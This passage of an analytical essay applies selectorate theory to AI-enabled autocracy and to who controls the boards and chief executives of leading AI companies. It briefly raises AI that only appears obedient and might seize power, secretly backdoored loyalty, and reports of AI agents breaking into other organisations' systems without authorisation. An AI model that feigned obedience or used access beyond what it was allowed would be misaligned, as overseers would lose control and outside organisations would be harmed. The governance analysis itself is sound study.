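Such a ruler would not necessarily govern worse. The insulation claim is about how badly she could govern without losing power, and a very rich ruler might still be generous because it would take little of her revenue. Suppose that AI raises revenue from $1,000 to $100,000. The ruler with ten supporters has to spend about $10,100 on them. With another $1,000, she could spend as much on the public as the state used to spend on everything. Von Knebel thinks elites might still provide basic services to consolidate their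 power, as the Gulf states do, and that these autocracies could be the most stable of all. Their citizens might live comfortably but would have no way to make their rulers keep providing for them.

### Finding out who is loyal

A ruler also benefits from knowing which of her supporters she can trust. Better surveillance would make the early period of her rule more dangerous for supporters, but much shorter. In the earlier illustration of this learning process, she had a 30 percent chance per round of spotting each supporter she distrusted, and the risk of dismissal for a supporter who had survived so far fell below 1 percent only in the eleventh round. If AI surveillance raised her chance to 90 percent, that risk would be 45 percent in the first round, 8 percent in the second and below 1 percent in the third.

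The claim that AI would free rulers from needing supporters assumes that surveillance identifies the right people. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that it often cannot, because any system that predicts disloyalty must set a threshold for calling someone a risk. A low threshold produces false alarms, which create grievances and overload the security services, while a high one misses real opponents. If a system is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, it will probably flag all ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that better AI can shift this trade-off but cannot remove it.

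That arithmetic is convincing for whole populations but applies much less to a ruler watching her own circle, where disloyalty is not so rare. If ten of 100 insiders are disloyal, the same system finds about ten of them and wrongly accuses about one loyal person. That mistake could still harm her, since it shows the other insiders that loyalty does not guarantee safety, and she has to pay insecure supporters more.

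Other objections apply to insiders at least as strongly. People who know that the state is watching change how they behave, and officials adjust the data to please their superiors. Insiders may even control the system. In 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Those officials used the system against citizens, but people with such access could also hide things from the ruler. However, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* that severe repression hides a dictator's popularity from the opposition as well as from the dictator, so opponents may not know how many people would join them.

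Surveillance also does not enforce rules by itself. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026), Lian argues that autocrats still rely on coercion and that the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. In Iran, for example, the government installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the hijab rules, but many women kept defying the rules, and in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The government still needed thousands of people who were willing to shoot. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived through extreme violence, including live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000.

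Some evidence suggests that AI helps governments control the public. Félix, Duarte and colleagues, in *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era*, note a correlation between the use of AI and lower social unrest. But this does not show that AI caused the calm, since stable governments may find it easier to buy and run such systems. Less unrest also does not mean that a leader is safe from a coup. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, trace how six AI systems came into use for policing, surveillance or military purposes, in countries ranging from the United States and the Netherlands to China and Russia. Their comparison shows that the tools exist and often escape oversight, but it does not establish whether they prolong anyone's rule. Gomes, in *AI-tocracy dynamics*, models how surveillance entrenches autocrats, but the results are numerical simulations.

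All of this concerns AI that helps a ruler's supporters do their work. The claim that AI will replace those supporters is still a forecast, because no ruler has yet had machines that could replace an army and a civil service.

### When no supporters are left

If W is zero, the private-goods formula still gives $100, but there is nobody to receive it. Without people who might defect, the leader and the challenger have nobody to bid for, so selectorate theory cannot predict who wins. That would depend on whom the AI systems obey.

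Unlike the loyal supporters in selectorate theory, obedient AI would not compare offers or worry about its place in the next coalition. It would not grow old either. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. A challenger would need to gain control of these systems, because promising them a share of the revenue would gain him nothing.

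AI might not free rulers from needing supporters, because AI systems do not automatically obey the head of state. Forethought expects strong pressure to make them follow the law as well as their leaders' orders, and the two could conflict in a constitutional crisis. Developers could also secretly make a system loyal to someone else, or outsiders could hack it. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term, partly because hostile systems can operate across borders and at great scale. An AI that only appeared obedient might eventually take power itself.

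A ruler with no visible supporters may still depend on someone. If one engineer or supplier can switch off her army, she needs that person's support, and W, the size of her winning coalition, is one. That person could remove her quickly and alone, while each of the many supporters she had before could do her only limited harm.

Forethought's proposed safeguards are meant to keep rulers dependent on other people. Different officers could control different military systems, or large groups of systems could need approval from several people before acting. The systems could also be designed to refuse illegal orders. Requiring more approvals raises W, the size of the winning coalition.

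In the model, the cost of winning approval depends on how easily the ruler can replace the approvers, as well as on how many there are. If she can dismiss them and choose others from a pool of 1,000, ten approvers cost her $101 of every $1,000. If only 20 people are eligible and she cannot change the list, ten approvers cost her $182. The small, fixed list makes them more independent, but she can still buy their approval with private goods and leave the public with nothing.

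## Whom the heads of AI companies must keep satisfied

A chief executive also needs the approval of a few people. *The Political Economy of Corporate Fraud* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2004) adapts selectorate theory to companies on this basis. The selectorate is the shareholders, or in practice the large ones, since someone with a handful of shares has almost no chance of joining the board. The winning coalition is the officers and directors whose support keeps the chief executive in the job. Private goods are these insiders' salaries and perks. "Public goods" are dividends and a rising share price, which benefit every shareholder in proportion to their shares.

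The loyalty norm works much the same way in a company as in a state. A typical company in the data has about 12 officers and directors. If it had 100 shareholders with one share each, a shareholder would have roughly a 12 percent chance of becoming one of a new chief executive's insiders. With a million shareholders, the chance is close to zero, so insiders stick with their current leader even after appalling results. Concentrated ownership makes insiders more willing to defect, but only until the chief executive is effectively the sole owner, since she has no reason to remove herself.

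Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the model on 372 randomly chosen American companies and 91 that had faced fraud allegations. Having three more coalition members was associated with a drop in insiders' share of total benefits from about 4 percent to 3, and with faster growth in market value. The estimated effect was smaller when they compared each company only with itself over time, though few companies had changed their structure much.

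The researchers reasoned that executives with large coalitions are more likely to lose their jobs over poor results, and so have more reason to lie about them. As they predicted, fraud allegations were more common at companies with larger coalitions, but they did not test whether executives at those companies were dismissed more often.

### Who can remove the chief executive

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the usual arrangement, in which a board selects and oversees the chief executive. A chief executive who controls the board's membership therefore has little to fear from it.

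| Company | Who chooses the board | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most votes | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace its members |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk, who controls most votes | Holders of most Class B shares, meaning Musk |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The board |
| Anthropic (structure planned for its share sale) | A trust chooses most directors, and the founders control the vote on the rest | The board |

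Zuckerberg had about 61 percent of Meta's votes in 2025, according to the company's proxy statement, but owned well under a fifth of its shares. His voting power comes from a special class of share that carries ten votes instead of one. A person who holds all the ten-vote shares can outvote everyone else if those shares make up just over one eleventh of the company's total.

SpaceX's rules further protect Musk from being removed. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost wrote in *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO*, on behalf of large public pension funds in New York and California, that he would have about 79 percent of the votes with 42 percent of the equity, and would be "unfireable" without his own consent. Fortune (2026) found that the registration statement SpaceX issued on 20 May contained every provision they had criticised. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) gives his voting share as 85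 percent.

Only Class B holders can vote to remove Musk, and he holds a majority of that class, so his winning coalition consists of him alone. If Class B made up a tenth of SpaceX, he would need only about 5 percent of the company to keep that majority. The majority becomes easier to keep when other insiders sell their Class B shares, because these become ordinary shares unless Musk buys them.

At OpenAI, investors and staff own most of the shares, but under the October 2025 restructuring the foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them. When the arrangement began, nearly the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, so the directors largely choose one another. The restructuring depends on an agreement with state attorneys general. If the structure lowered the price of a share sale, a critic quoted by Fortune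 (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask them to modify the agreement.

Anthropic's arrangement is harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees will get a class of shares with votes only on certain matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of stock, of which the public can buy one.

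The trust's power also has limits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes rules under which a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, with the required majority growing over time. The supermajority rule here protects the trustees rather than the leader, as it does in the basic model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the new filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and expects the founders to run the company indefinitely.

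On that reading, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, must satisfy the trustees in ordinary times, but could survive their opposition with the backing of his co-founders and staff. How many founders he needs depends on their company's rules. If it decides by simple majority, four people control 50.1 percent of the general vote. Bueno de Mesquita made a similar point about India at the Harvard Growth Lab, saying that where a village head or other broker controls a bloc of votes, the winning coalition is smaller than the electoral rules suggest.

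### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. The board had six members, including Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, the company's president. The other four voted to remove Altman. If one of them had sided with him, the vote would have tied and he would have kept his job, so his winning coalition was formally three people, including himself.

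Almost none of the people who brought Altman back had a vote on the board. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted against Altman, signed it too. Other investors also pressed for his return. Within five days of the dismissal, after two interim chief executives, the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

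OpenAI's directors could remove Altman as chief executive, but they could not give his successor a working company. Any chief executive needed most of the research staff, so the staff belonged to the winning coalition regardless of the bylaws. Microsoft probably belonged to it too, because it supplied both money and computing power.

Microsoft's offer also removed the usual risk of defection. Employees who abandoned OpenAI's board could expect a job at OpenAI if Altman returned and at Microsoft if he did not. They also had a financial motive, since the crisis threatened a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Many also seem to have liked Altman. Both were reasons to support him, so we can't tell from this episode whether money or affinity mattered more.

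The employees' threat to walk out does count against the idea that only small groups can act together, which is part of Kaire's argument about dictators. Hundreds of people coordinated over a weekend, helped by a public letter that became safer to sign with each new name. The threat worked because nobody could replace them quickly. If AI took over most of a company's research, a walkout would frighten its board much less.

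Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia involved a different outsider, the US government. He resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. NPR reported that the directors cited input from the government when they said his return posed no national security risk, and that President Trump claimed credit. The government has no vote on Nvidia's board, but it decides where Nvidia may export its chips, so directors have a strong reason to want its approval. It is less clear whether that approval was essential, since a president can claim credit for a decision the board would have made anyway.

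### Satisfying shareholders is not satisfying the public

The analogy between companies and states fails on what counts as a public good. A larger winning coalition in a democracy includes more of the people whom policy affects, but in a company it includes more shareholders, who may be the only people to benefit from a high share price.

Suppose releasing a model early would add $10 billion to a company's value and do $50 billion of damage to outsiders. A founder who controls every vote would gain from the release, but so would a million small shareholders. Moving power from the founder to the shareholders would therefore not change the decision.

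Investors who own a little of everything are a partial exception. A pension fund with 1 percent of every listed company would gain $100 million from the release. If half the damage fell on other listed companies, the fund would lose $250 million and should oppose the release. It would still have no financial reason to care about harm to people whose losses don't affect share prices.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with those of the people the company affects and with a stated public purpose. Both are incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce this requirement, so the public has to rely on members of the selectorate to defend its interests.

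The foundation and the trust instead give power over the board to people who are supposed to care about the mission. This changes what the chief executive's supporters want without increasing their number. Selectorate theory gives reason to expect trouble, because a leader can usually satisfy a coalition as small as a handful of trustees with private goods. Barring trustees from having a financial stake is a sensible defence. But the independent directors who dismissed Altman had no equity in OpenAI either, and their independence did not help them once staff and investors had turned against them.

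### Evidence from parties and boards

Political parties are a closer comparison to companies than countries are, because party leaders usually cannot imprison their rivals. *Why Some Leaders Die Hard (and Others Don't)* (Ennser-Jedenastik and Schumacher, 2015) draws on selectorate theory to study 525 leaders of about 100 parties in 14 countries between 1965 and 2012. Leaders whom ordinary members could remove lasted 4.3 years on average, compared with about seven years for those whom a party conference, a party council or the party's members of parliament could remove. After adjusting for election results and other factors, the study found that the risk of removal was 83 percent higher under a membership vote than under a conference.

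That supports the tenure claim only for the jump to a mass membership. Leaders who answered to a council did not last significantly longer than those who answered to a conference, although a conference usually involves many more people. Company boards are all small, so the party evidence gives little reason to expect that adding five directors would make a chief executive less secure.

The results on performance are less clear. Losing more than one percentage point of the vote roughly doubled a leader's risk of removal, while gaining votes brought little protection. Defeat appeared more dangerous for leaders who faced a membership vote, as the insulation claim predicts. But when Ennser-Jedenastik and Schumacher estimated the effect of election results separately for each kind of party, it was significant only where conferences removed the leader. Party members also have their own interest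 in winning votes, so a lost election is more like a falling share price than like harm to the public.

David Yermack (1996) studied 452 large American industrial companies and found that those with small boards had higher market values, and that their chief executives faced a stronger threat of dismissal for performing badly. If directors are the winning coalition, selectorate theory predicts the reverse. A likely explanation, which Kaire gives for dictators, is that a small group can coordinate against a leader more easily than a large one.

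*Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2008) complicates Yermack's result on market value. It found that larger boards were associated with higher value at complex companies, which may need more advice. This finding concerns value, not dismissal, so it does not support the prediction that a chief executive with a small board is safer.

### What the 2026 incidents can tell us

An AI company would perform badly for the public if it harmed people who are neither its shareholders nor its staff. A plausible case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. According to Tech Policy Press,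 eight other state attorneys general had sued in October over harms to ChatGPT users, including children. OpenAI defends its protections, and the allegations remain unproven. Altman was still chief executive at the end of November.

His survival may not be due to a small coalition, because investors who were pleased with OpenAI's revenue growth would have kept him under almost any voting rule. Third-quarter revenue was almost three times what it had been a year earlier, according to The Next Web, although the company was still making large losses. Separating the two explanations would require cases in which a company harmed the public while its investors were unhappy, or in which its investors were happy but many other people had a say.

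We should also expect most chief executives to survive a few months anyway, even if they perform badly. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite an estimate by Michael Weisbach (1988) that even among companies with the worst tenth of share returns, only 6.1 percent changed their chief executive. If that is an annual rate, the chance of removal over four months is about 2 percent. If a board were three times as likely to remove its chief executive, he or she would still have about a 94 percent chance of keeping the job over those four months.

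Comparing companies does not help much either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own. Amodei and Zuckerberg also kept their jobs. The outcome was the same at all three companies despite their very different control structures, so it provides no evidence about which structure makes a leader more accountable.

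Counting dismissals also misses cases where the threat of removal changes a leader's behavior. Bueno de Mesquita argued at the Harvard Growth Lab that leaders anticipate threats and change course to avoid them, so a removal usually means that someone miscalculated. A chief executive who feared the board might therefore survive by becoming more careful. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model after it fell short in alignment tests. The company may have been responding to pressure from directors, regulators or customers, or simply following its own policy. Evidence about how companies make such decisions would reveal more about accountability than the fact that Altman still has his job.

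### The complaint that nobody elected them

When CBS's *60 Minutes* asked Amodei in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman to make decisions about AI, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," and gave this as a reason for regulation. Altman had told Bloomberg in June 2023 that nobody should trust one person with this technology and that the board could fire him. The board did fire him five months later, but he returned as CEO within a week.

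Zuckerberg has defended founder control by saying that it protects long-term decisions. In a 2019 recording published by The Verge, he told staff that without it he would have lost his job several times. The argument is reasonable with regard to investors who want quick profits, but it is a poor answer to people outside the company, because founder control protects bad long-term decisions as well as good ones.

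Customers can still constrain these executives by leaving for rivals, and courts can do so by awarding damages. In the model, these pressures mostly work through revenue, much as a recession threatens an autocrat by leaving less money for supporters. They are weakest when the people harmed are not customers and cannot easily prove their losses in court. Competition can even increase the harm if it rewards the company that releases a risky product first.

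Regulators can sometimes act against a company's leader directly. In 2018, Musk agreed to give up the chairmanship of Tesla for three years to settle a fraud suit by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, though he stayed on as chief executive. Even a founder who can outvote all the other shareholders may still have to obey a court or a regulator.

The US government has so far left much of this work to the companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from six of them, including Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang and Brockman, signed a voluntary accord that creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message as "police yourselves." As Mascellino describes it, the accord calls for each company to monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls and bring in an independent external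 auditor. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. Without legal powers, the committee could embarrass a chief executive but not remove one.

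The board committees will differ in strength even if every company carries out the accord faithfully. At Meta and SpaceX, directors would be judging a founder whose votes decide whether they keep their seats. A committee at OpenAI or Anthropic has a better chance of acting on a bad report, but the research on corporate fraud suggests that executives who can lose their jobs over bad results have more reason to hide them. External auditors are therefore most useful where the board is strong enough to punish failure. Where the founder controls the board, auditors also need to report to someone with power over the founder, such as a regulator. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the accord's measures into law, which could give a regulator that power.
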